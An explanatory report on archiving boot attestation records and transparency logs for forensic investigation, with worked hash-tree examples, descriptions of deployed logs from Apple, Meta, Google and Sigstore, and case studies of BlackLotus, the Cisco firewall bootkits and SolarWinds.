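The verifier already receives most of this evidence, so it is the natural place to keep a copy. An investigation needs more than a stored "pass" or "fail", though that could be enough for the daily operation of many systems. Suppose a server starts on 3 March with a boot loader whose hash begins 7b20, which is on the company's list of reference values. In June the vendor announces a flaw in that loader, and the company removes 7b20 from the list. In July an investigator wants to know whether the server ever ran it. A stored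 "pass" doesn't show which loader ran, but the event log from March contains the 7b20 entry. The investigator also needs the March list of reference values to see why the server passed, since it should have failed under the July list.

| What to save | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The signed report, byte for byte | It fixes the register values, and any change to it breaks the signature |
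| The event log | It names the individual programs, and replaying it shows whether someone edited it |
| The nonce | It ties the report to one request |
| The certificates and revocation lists | The issuer may later change them or shut down the server that supplied them |
| The time | The investigator has to line the start up with other events |
| The verdict, with the verifier's version | It shows what the relying party acted on |
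| The reference values and policy then in force | They explain the verdict |

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes a live system whose servers run AI features on users' messages inside confidential virtual machines. Each server gives a connecting phone a bundle containing the processor's signed report, the phone's nonce, AMD's certificates, proofs that Meta logged the software, and a signed revocation list. The bundle is meant for checking a connection, so a company that archived these bundles would need to add the time, the verdict and the policy.

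The certificates can be better evidence than the attestation report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of Meta's system, which found that the phone read the AMD firmware's patch level from the report, where compromised firmware could falsify it. Meta changed its check to use the patch level in the reporting key's certificate, which AMD signs. An archive without that certificate would keep only the patch level that the firmware could falsify.

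The date of a report is harder to preserve, because a nonce proves freshness only to the verifier, and later readers have to trust the verifier's record of when it sent the nonce. A corrupt administrator could obtain a clean report in July and file it under March. Each signed report includes a count of TPM resets, which makes this backdating harder because the July report would have a higher count than its neighbours in the archive. The count also exposes missing records. If consecutive archived reports from one server have counts of 41, 42 and 44, the server started once without anyone archiving the evidence.

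A company can also enter the hash of each record in an append-only log as the record arrives. That also protects old records if their signatures become forgeable, as some might after the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026. A forger could then produce a convincing report dated March, but could not add its hash to the log's March entries.

### A hash tree with eight entries

A PCR is a kind of append-only record, but checking one entry means replaying the entire list. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, allows much shorter checks. The log's operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left.

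In the table, joining a and b gives (31a + b) mod 997, the same insecure toy rule as in the earlier PCR example. The eight numbers in the first row represent the hashes of eight entries.

| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 78, 23, 56, **89**, 34, 67 |
| Pairs | 417, 447, 828, 124 |
| Groups of four | 413, 867 |
| Root | 709 |

Suppose a verifier knows the root, 709, and wants proof that entry 6 is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: 56, 124 and 413. The verifier then does the following:

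1. It hashes entry 6 itself and gets 89.
2. It joins 56 and 89 to get 828.
3. It joins 828 and 124 to get 867.
4. It joins 413 and 867 to get 709, which matches the root.

This is an inclusion proof. If the operator had changed entry 6 so that its hash was 90, the same steps would end at 740. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find three other hashes that lead from a false entry to the right root.

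Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover. Three hashes are enough for 8 entries, and 20 are enough for 1,048,576. With SHA-256, a proof for a log of a million entries is 640 bytes long, while the entry hashes alone take up about 32 megabytes. A laptop or a boot loader can check the proof without downloading the log.

The other proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer version of the log extends an older one. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the root and the number of entries. Suppose the verifier saved the checkpoint when the log had six entries. The root was then 670, from joining 413 (entries 1 to 4) and 828 (entries 5 and 6). To prove that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one, the operator sends 413, 828 and 124 (entries 7 and 8). The verifier joins the first two and gets the old root, 670. It then joins 828 and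 124 to get 867, and joins 413 and 867 to get the new root, 709. The same 413 and 828 produced both roots, so the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had deleted or altered entry 3, the 413 would be different and no set of hashes would give both roots.

### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass both proofs by keeping two logs. Suppose everyone has seen the eight-entry log with root 709. The operator shows one target a ninth entry for a malicious boot loader, and shows security researchers a ninth entry for an ordinary release. Both logs correctly extend the eight-entry log. The target's laptop accepts the malicious loader because the log it was shown contains it, and the researchers never see that entry. This is a split view, and it stays hidden unless the laptop and the researchers compare roots.

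A witness is an independent organisation that compares a log's checkpoints on behalf of clients. It remembers the last checkpoint it saw, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and adds its signature only if the proof is correct. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a format for these signatures and says that clients can require a quorum of them before trusting an inclusion proof. An honest witness signs only one version of the log's history, so an operator who wants to maintain two versions has to get enough signatures for each.

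How much this helps depends on the size of the quorum. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, any two quorums share at least three witnesses, so a split view requires three dishonest ones. With a quorum of two, the operator could show one version to two honest witnesses and another version to two others, without any witness cheating. The log's users and inspectors also need to rely on the same witnesses. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures, the operator can give each group its own log if the two groups trust entirely different witnesses.

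Witnesses do not read the entries. In a firmware log, the example given in transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network*, a witness could not judge whether the firmware was legitimate. A monitor, who knows what the publisher meant to release, looks for anything else. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, people often do some of the checks and wrongly believe that they have verified everything. Witnessing services are also new. The site lists test witnesses that Google runs and says the production witness is still in preparation.

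### What the deployed logs hold

Most of these logs are modelled on Certificate Transparency, which requires the companies that issue website certificates to publish them. Google credits it with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates. Browsers generally accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate, but the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that clients of newer logs check the proof of inclusion.

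Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that the company publishes measurements of all the code on the service's servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request only to the keys of servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple, or someone who had broken into Apple, would therefore have to log any other software before servers running it could receive requests.

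Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when related updates come out, if sooner. A malicious release could therefore serve users for weeks before an outsider could examine it, although the log entry would remain as evidence. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the software and start it in a virtual machine.

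In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. Such registers of known machines defend against stolen processor keys. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

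Cloudflare, rather than Meta, keeps WhatsApp's log, which Meta describes as a simple log and not a hash tree. Cloudflare signs each hash with a time and a sequence number, and anyone can fetch the latest entries. This structure is weaker than a witnessed hash tree because users have to trust Cloudflare not to drop or rewrite entries, which a witnessed tree would let others detect. The log has broad coverage, which includes program files, AI models, system prompts (the standing instructions to a model), revocation lists, and the identities of approved processors. Each entry expires, after weeks for the basic virtual machine image and after months for a model.

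**Sigstore** is a public service that lets developers sign software without guarding a long-lived key. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate for a temporary key, signs the software and discards the key. The signature then goes into Sigstore's log, Rekor, which prevents anyone from making such a signature and then hiding it, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. NVIDIA's AICR project now records its own signed statements in Rekor by default. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the redesigned log was ready for general use, and its *Rekor v2* says the new log has witnessing built in. Sigstore says the older version is in maintenance mode.

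Sigstore's availability target for the public Rekor server is 99.5%, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. A server that had to query Rekor each time it started could be unable to run for that long. Publishers can avoid this by shipping the software with its inclusion proof, which can be checked offline.

Google runs a log for the system software of its Pixel phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, the log covers the Pixel 6 and later models, and each entry holds a build's name and its digest, a single hash covering the operating system images. The phone's verified boot uses the same digest. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* shows how an owner can connect the phone to a computer, read out the digest and run a program that checks the inclusion proof. This check relies on the phone's own operating system to report the true digest, so malware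 that controls the operating system could report the digest of a genuine release instead. Google offers a fuller procedure for owners who want more certainty.

Since 1 May 2026 a similar log has covered Google's Android apps and the system modules that update separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* explains that although a signature shows a file came from Google, a validly signed file could also come from an insider, a thief with the signing key or a leaked internal build. *Binaries Under Doormats*, by davek, adds the case of a court secretly ordering a company to send one user an altered update. The company could still comply, but the update would appear in the public log.

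**SCITT.** The IETF is standardising a more general log called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Its *SCITT Architecture* (2026), published as RFC 9943, compares the central service to a notary. A company signs a statement about a product, such as a firmware maker's list of reference values or an auditor's finding. The service checks the statement against its own policy, records it and returns a receipt. The check determines only whether the service accepts the statement, so a recorded statement may still be false.

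*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which defines the programming interface, was still a draft in May. Until the interface is final, a buyer cannot assume that one supplier's client will work with another's service.

### From a release to a particular machine

All these logs list software that somebody published or approved, but not which machines ran it or when. To show that server 17 ran a given release on 3 March, an investigator needs that server's archived attestation records, and can then look up their hashes in the release log.

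| Hash in the server's record | Hash in the release log | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The server ran published software, which may still have a known flaw |
| Yes | No | The software came from an intruder or an internal build, or the publisher failed to log it |
| No | Yes | There is no evidence that this server ran the release |

The two hashes have to be computed the same way. PC firmware leaves out the attached signature when it measures a boot loader, so the value in the event log differs from the ordinary hash of the file. An investigator who overlooks this would place a healthy loader in the middle row.

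Apple's design connects releases to servers at each request, and the user's device can keep a record. Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025) explains how to export a list of the requests the device sent to Private Cloud Compute. The list covers the last 15 minutes by default or the last seven days, and the user can switch it off. Someone who suspects a problem a month later has no list unless they exported one at the time.

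Apple designed the servers themselves to keep few records, for privacy. They produce only metrics and logs that staff have specified in advance and reviewed, with no general-purpose logging. The encryption key for the data disk changes at every restart. An AI company that protects model weights has a different priority and can keep far more detailed records of its machines, like the key-release records described earlier, without storing what users wrote.

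Even a complete archive misses whatever the machine did not measure. Trail of Bits found that Meta's virtual machines loaded a configuration file after taking their measurements. A malicious insider could have used a setting in that file to load a library that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed. The machines also did not measure the hardware description tables supplied by the host, which a malicious host could have used to define a fake device with access to protected memory. Neither attack would have been visible in the archived reports. The audit found 28 issues, including eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four, leaving eight that the auditors rated as low severity or informational.

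### How far "immutable" goes

An operator can change or delete these records on its own disks, although vendors often describe them as immutable. The hash tree lets others detect the change, but only if someone has kept an earlier checkpoint. Lavagnino (2026), in *What Makes a Log Transparent?*, therefore treats such logs as a way to detect problems so that users can respond.

An inclusion proof shows that a log contains an entry. If the log is in order of arrival, there is no equally short proof that an entry is missing, so someone has to read the whole log. Even then, a missing entry may be harmless. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* notes that Google apps last updated before 1 May 2026 will not appear in the new log, so an unlisted app may just be old. The most reliable remedy is to require an entry before granting access,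 as Apple's devices do. A key server can likewise write the attestation record to the log before it releases the key, so that a machine without a record never receives the weights.

**False entries.** A log accepts any entry with a valid signature. If a thief steals a vendor's signing key and logs a malicious boot loader, the hash tree protects that entry just as it protects the true ones. The log still makes the theft easier to discover, because devices that require a log entry will reject the loader unless the thief has logged it. The vendor can then find the false entry, but only if someone there compares each new entry with the vendor's own list of builds and investigates any extra one.

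An archive of attestation records has the same weakness with forged reports, such as those made with a root secret from an AMD Milan processor. Nobody can remove the forged record, so the operator has to append a correction. Meta similarly revokes software through a list that it publishes every three hours. Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours, which limits how long an attacker can present an old one.

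**Retention and privacy.** If a log keeps a record's hash for ten years but the record itself is deleted after 30 days, the hash is of little use. Records from staff laptops may have to be deleted, however, because start times reveal when the owner works, and a law or a contract may require the company to remove them. A company can meet both needs by keeping the records in ordinary storage and putting only their hashes in the log. It can then delete a record without breaking the log's hash tree, and the remaining hash shows that a record once existed.

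Each record should include a random value that the company deletes along with the record. Otherwise someone could guess the contents, for instance a known employee's laptop and a start time, and confirm the guess by hashing it. Public logs can also leak business information, since the date of a new entry may reveal that a release is coming. Meta publishes only hashes of its models and system prompts, so outsiders can tell that a prompt has changed but not what it now contains.

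**Hashes without source code.** People review source code, but a machine measures the compiled file, and compiling the same source twice often produces two different files because the compiler may insert the time or a folder name, or order the files differently. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing the compiler version, the date and the order. The messaging app Signal has reproducible builds for Android. According to davek, who helped publish Google's announcement, Apple makes them impossible for iPhone apps.

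Private Cloud Compute has no reproducible builds either. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to reverse-engineer Apple's programs to compare them with the documentation. They also tested the live service between December 2025 and March 2026. Each request carries tokens to show that the device may use the service. When the researchers overwrote the signature on one token with zeros, the servers still answered, although Apple's published source code checks that signature. The flaw did not let outsiders in, because a request also needs another valid token. Apple describes that other token as single-use, but it worked between two and five times.

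The researchers concluded that the signature check exists but is switched off. A setting might explain this. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, includes properties that Apple can change while a server is running. If one of these turned off the check, the servers could have run exactly the logged software throughout, and comparing hashes would not have revealed that the check was off.

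Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible images for WhatsApp but that full reproducibility was still difficult. Reproducible builds are easier for small programs that change less often, such as a company's own boot software or key server. If the company stores the source, the compiler and the build settings with each reference value, whoever approves the hash can rebuild the program.

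## Case reports: what boot records told investigators

The usefulness of boot records to investigators varied across three well-documented attacks. In one, Windows had kept records that contained evidence of the intrusion. In another, the devices apparently kept no records that investigators could use. In the last, the malicious code carried a genuine signature, so a verifier would have approved it.

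### BlackLotus: an old boot manager with a valid signature

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system. It was the first publicly known bootkit to bypass UEFI Secure Boot, and it worked on fully patched Windows 11 PCs. Its seller advertised it on hacking forums for $5,000 from at least October 2022. ESET (2023) published the first analysis the following March, after its security products detected one of the bootkit's components.

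The bypass was a rollback attack. In January 2022 Microsoft had fixed a flaw in several Windows boot programs, CVE-2022-21894, but it had not revoked the flawed versions, so firmware still accepted their signatures. An intruder who already had administrator rights ran an installer that carried the old files or downloaded them from Microsoft's own server. The attack then went as follows:

1. **Preparation.** The installer turned off the Windows feature that keeps unsigned code out of the kernel. It also suspended BitLocker, which would otherwise have asked for the recovery key at the next start and alerted the owner. It replaced the current boot manager with the flawed one, added its own boot settings and restarted the PC.
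2. **Exploit.** The firmware checked the old boot manager's signature and ran it. Windows boot programs hold a Secure Boot policy in memory, which forbids dangerous start-up options. One of the attacker's settings forced the policy above a certain memory address, and another removed all memory above that address. With the policy gone, the boot program accepted options that disable signature checks and loaded the attacker's code.
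3. **A new key.** Shim, the Linux loader, also accepts software signed with keys that the PC's owner has added. Windows cannot change that list of keys, but code that runs before Windows can. The attacker's code added its own key, put a genuine shim in the boot manager's place, deleted the exploit files and restarted the PC again.
4. **Every later start.** The firmware accepted shim, and shim accepted the bootkit because the attacker's key had signed it. The bootkit altered Windows in memory as it loaded, disabled Microsoft's Defender antivirus and ran a program that fetched further malware.

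From the fourth step on, every signature check succeeded. Revoking the old boot managers at that point would not have removed the bootkit, because it no longer used them. But the attacker evidently expected the TPM's registers to change, which would have triggered BitLocker's recovery screen.

### What the Windows logs contained

Microsoft's incident responders examined infected PCs and published a guide for other investigators in April 2023. It lists six kinds of trace.

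| Where to look | What BlackLotus leaves there |
|---|---|
| Boot partition, files | Boot files with unexpected dates, which Windows refuses to open because the bootkit has locked them |
| Boot partition, folders | A leftover "system32" folder that the installer used |
| Windows registry | The kernel's code check set to "off" |
| Windows event logs | Defender stopping for an unknown reason |
| Network records | The Windows login program making connections to the internet |
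| Measured-boot logs | Two additional programs in the start-up sequence |

Microsoft warns that many of these traces mean little on their own. For example, an administrator may have turned off the kernel's code check to make an old driver work.

Windows saves a copy of the TPM event log for each restart in its measured-boot logs. An investigator can compare consecutive files to see which programs appeared or disappeared. On an infected PC, grubx64.efi and winload.efi appear once BlackLotus becomes active. Grubx64.efi is the bootkit, under the name that Linux systems use for the GRUB boot loader, and winload.efi is the original Windows boot manager, which the installer renamed. Shim has the boot manager's usual file name, so a search by name would miss it, but its hash differs from the boot manager's.

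This comparison shows that the infection happened between two starts. The start in the second step never reached Windows, so Windows presumably saved no log for it, but archived TPM reports would show a gap in the reset count.

The logs are ordinary files on a disk that the bootkit controls. ESET describes no attempt to edit them, but a more careful attacker could have altered the logs of earlier starts, and nobody can check those logs without archived signed reports.

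Comparing boot logs from many machines can reveal malware that nobody has seen before. Rapid7's *How To Hunt For UEFI Malware Using Velociraptor* (2024) shows how to collect the logs with Velociraptor, an open-source tool that queries many computers at once. The tool extracts the path and hash of each boot program, and the investigator looks for values that few machines share, such as a program listed by only three laptops out of 7,000. Velociraptor can also collect each machine's Secure Boot lists, but not the attacker's key, because the key is in shim's list, which Windows cannot read.

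Microsoft had too many flawed boot managers to list one by one, and it took years to close the gap. Ogbuanya (2024) described the protections that April in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*. According to an editor's note from that June, Microsoft was still evaluating when to make them compulsory, more than two years after it had fixed the original flaw.

Attackers were still using the same approach in October 2026. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that intruders with administrator access to Central Asian diplomatic networks used signed boot programs that nobody had revoked. A verifier that checked PCR 4 against current loaders should have rejected those PCs.

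### Cisco firewalls: tampering on models without verified boot

In May 2025 several governments asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco (2025) disclosed the campaign on 25 September. The attackers had exploited previously unknown flaws in the firewalls' VPN service, which many organisations use to let staff connect remotely. They had also turned off logging and crashed devices to prevent diagnosis. On some firewalls they had altered ROMMON, the firmware that starts the device, so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades.

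Britain's National Cyber Security Centre analysed the malware in *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025). RayInitiator is a bootkit that the attackers wrote into the firewall's boot loader. As the device started, RayInitiator altered each stage in memory and then restored most of the code it had changed. The hook it left in the main firewall program waited for a VPN request containing two codes unique to that victim. The request also carried a second program, LINE VIPER, which ran only in memory and could record network traffic, let the attackers' devices past the login checks and suppress selected log messages.

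Investigators found RayInitiator on firewalls that dated from 2012 and did not check the signatures of their early boot software. Cisco reported altered ROMMON only on models without Secure Boot, and reported no successful compromise of any kind on models with it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, stated in *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive to federal agencies, that Secure Boot on Cisco's newer Firepower devices would detect the ROMMON change.

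The comparison favours verified boot, but it is observational. Nobody reported that the attackers tried and failed to alter the boot firmware of a newer model. The newer models also have different hardware, so malware written for the old ones might not have run on them. Cisco worked with a limited set of affected customers, and investigators look hardest at the models where they have already found something.

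Part of the comparison later proved wrong. In April 2026 CISA and the NCSC disclosed FIRESTARTER, a back door on a federal agency's Firepower device. According to CISA's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026), the attackers probably broke in early in September 2025 and installed the back door before the 25th. A model with Secure Boot was therefore already compromised when Cisco said it had seen no such case. The agency installed Cisco's patches, but the back door survived, and the attackers used it to return in March 2026. Cisco now lists seven affected product series, none of them in the older ASA 5500-X line.

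FIRESTARTER survived restarts without having to break Secure Boot. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, explains that the malware altered a list of commands that the device runs as it starts, after the stages that Secure Boot protects. When an administrator restarted the device, the malware saved a copy of itself and added commands to the list to launch that copy. Once it was running again, it restored the original list and deleted the saved copy. CISA adds that it also reset the list's timestamp to match the original. An investigator who examined the disk between restarts would have found very little evidence of it.

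The narrower claim that nobody has reported altered ROMMON on a model with Secure Boot is still true. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence that verified boot made this kind of tampering harder, but not that the newer models were safe.

### What the firewall investigators had to work with

CISA found FIRESTARTER because its network monitoring picked up suspicious connections from the device. Forensic work on the device confirmed the malware, and CISA calls memory analysis its primary way of finding it elsewhere. CISA does not know the exact date the attackers installed the back door.

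A log of program hashes like IMA's, stored off the device, would have kept FIRESTARTER's entry after the file was gone, and the first such entry would have dated the installation, unless the attackers already controlled the kernel.

Hashes would also have distinguished the attackers' program from a legitimate one, whatever their names. Cisco's published advice is to look for a running process called lina_cs, but a legitimate process with that name sometimes gets stuck and causes a false alarm, and the attackers can rename theirs.

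Investigators would have to compare such hashes with those of Cisco's own software rather than with a list of known malware. The NCSC published no hashes for RayInitiator or LINE VIPER because each copy is specific to its victim, so a hash from one victim would not match another's. Any altered copy of Cisco's software would still have a different hash from the original.

The patched software for the old firewalls does produce one start-up record. When it starts, it checks ROMMON. If it finds the known tampering, it removes the changes, writes a file called firmware_update.log and restarts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Cisco ASA and FTD devices* (2025) asks organisations that find this file to preserve it and get in touch. The file can show that somebody altered the device and roughly when the update found the tampering, but not when the attack happened.

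Pulling the power cord removes FIRESTARTER because the malware cannot save itself first, but it also erases the memory that investigators need. CISA therefore told federal agencies not to cut the power until they had collected evidence (quoted in Help Net Security, *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug*, 2026). Start-up records archived off the device would survive even if responders cut the power first.

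### SolarWinds: malicious code with a genuine signature

In 2020 intruders who had broken into SolarWinds' build system put a back door into Orion, the company's network management product. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. When a build of Orion began, their malware swapped one source file for an altered copy, then restored the original when the build ended. SolarWinds signed the result as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The security firm FireEye discovered the back door that December while investigating a breach of its own network.

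Start-up checks would not have detected the malicious library. Orion is an application, so Secure Boot and PCRs 0 to 7 do not cover it. A customer who also measured applications would have found that the library's hash matched the value for SolarWinds' official release. Repeating a reproducible build on a separate machine could have exposed the change.

A fleet-wide record of hashes would still have been useful after the discovery. Once FireEye published the hash of the library, a company could have searched the record for every server that had loaded it, including servers since upgraded or retired. The record would also have shown when each server first loaded it. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a server that first loaded it on 1 April and received a clean version on 3 April was probably never under the attackers' control. A server that kept it from April to December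 would have needed a full investigation.

Such a record has to be kept long enough to cover the start of an attack. The malicious updates went out from March 2020, about nine months before they were discovered, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days would have had none left from that spring.

The intruders used the back door for further attacks on only a small fraction of the customers who had installed it. At some victims they stole the private key that an authorisation server used to sign login tokens, which let them create valid tokens on their own computers. The server's start-up measurements would have stayed the same, because copying a key does not alter the boot software. The useful evidence was the server's list of the tokens it had issued. If a cloud service accepted a token that is not on that list, someone probably forged it. A key server that records every release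 allows the same comparison, but a stolen decryption key, unlike a stolen signing key, may be usable without contacting any service that keeps logs.

### Questions that start-up records can and cannot answer

The cases suggest which questions a company could settle from an archive of event logs, signed reports and access decisions.

| Question | How to answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines ran this version? | Search the archive for its hash | Firmware logs stop at the boot loader, so applications need a system such as IMA |
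| When did this machine change? | Compare the logs of consecutive starts | The answer is an interval, which is long for a server that seldom restarts |
| Which machines differ from the rest? | Look for hashes that few machines share | New models and test versions are also rare |
| Did an unverified machine receive a credential? | Match each credential with the attestation result at the time | A forged credential has no entry, so the services that accept credentials need logs too |

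Suppose that server 17 failed its check at 13:52 and that a storage service delivered encrypted weights to it at 14:10. If the key server's record shows that it refused to release the key and did not release it later, server 17 probably could not decrypt the weights. If the record shows a release at 14:05, the investigator should look for the policy change that allowed it.

Microsoft's responders could tell from the logs that grubx64.efi had run, but ESET learned what it did by reverse-engineering samples. A company therefore has to save a copy of each unfamiliar program before an intruder deletes it.

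**What the intruder copied.** Boot records do not show what data left a machine. LINE VIPER gave the attackers access to the federal firewall's passwords, certificates and private keys. It is safest to assume that they took everything they could reach, so Cisco tells owners of compromised firewalls to replace all three. Evidence that model weights were copied would be in storage and network logs, but a company cannot replace leaked weights as it can passwords or keys.

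**Intrusions that stay in memory.** LINE VIPER arrived in a network request and did not need to be written to disk. One of its modules could force a restart after a delay, which would have wiped LINE VIPER from memory. On a device with a TPM, the records of the next start would look normal except for an extra reset in the TPM's count.

### Why so few reports credit these records

Very few public incident reports say that attestation records helped. In the BlackLotus case, measured-boot logs helped identify infected PCs, but these were local files, not signed reports that a remote verifier had checked. They were used only after ESET had found the malware by other means. There appears to be no public report of an attack on AI infrastructure in 2025 or 2026 in which investigators relied on boot records or blamed their absence. Eclypsium's altered models came from a demonstration, not an intrusion.

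One explanation is that such attacks are rare. ESET wrote in 2023 that researchers had found only a few UEFI bootkits in real use, and most intruders can get what they want with a stolen password or session token. Another is that investigators lack the tools to see these attacks. *Peacock* (2026), a paper that proposes a firmware monitoring system, contrasts the mature tools for investigating operating systems with the lack of tools for the stage before the operating system loads. Both explanations could be true, since the count leaves out undetected bootkits.

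Companies may also have the records and not use them. Windows automatically writes measured-boot logs on PCs with an active TPM, but someone has to collect and compare them. In the federal firewall case, the back door was in place for about six months while the public evidence suggested that this type of device was unaffected, so a lack of evidence of compromise does not show that a device is safe.

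Successful checks would also leave little public trace. If a key server refuses an altered machine, the company may reinstall the software without publishing an incident report. The public cases therefore cannot show how often attestation prevents an attack. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many machines failed attestation in a year and how many of those failures were caused by updates, by faults and by intrusions.
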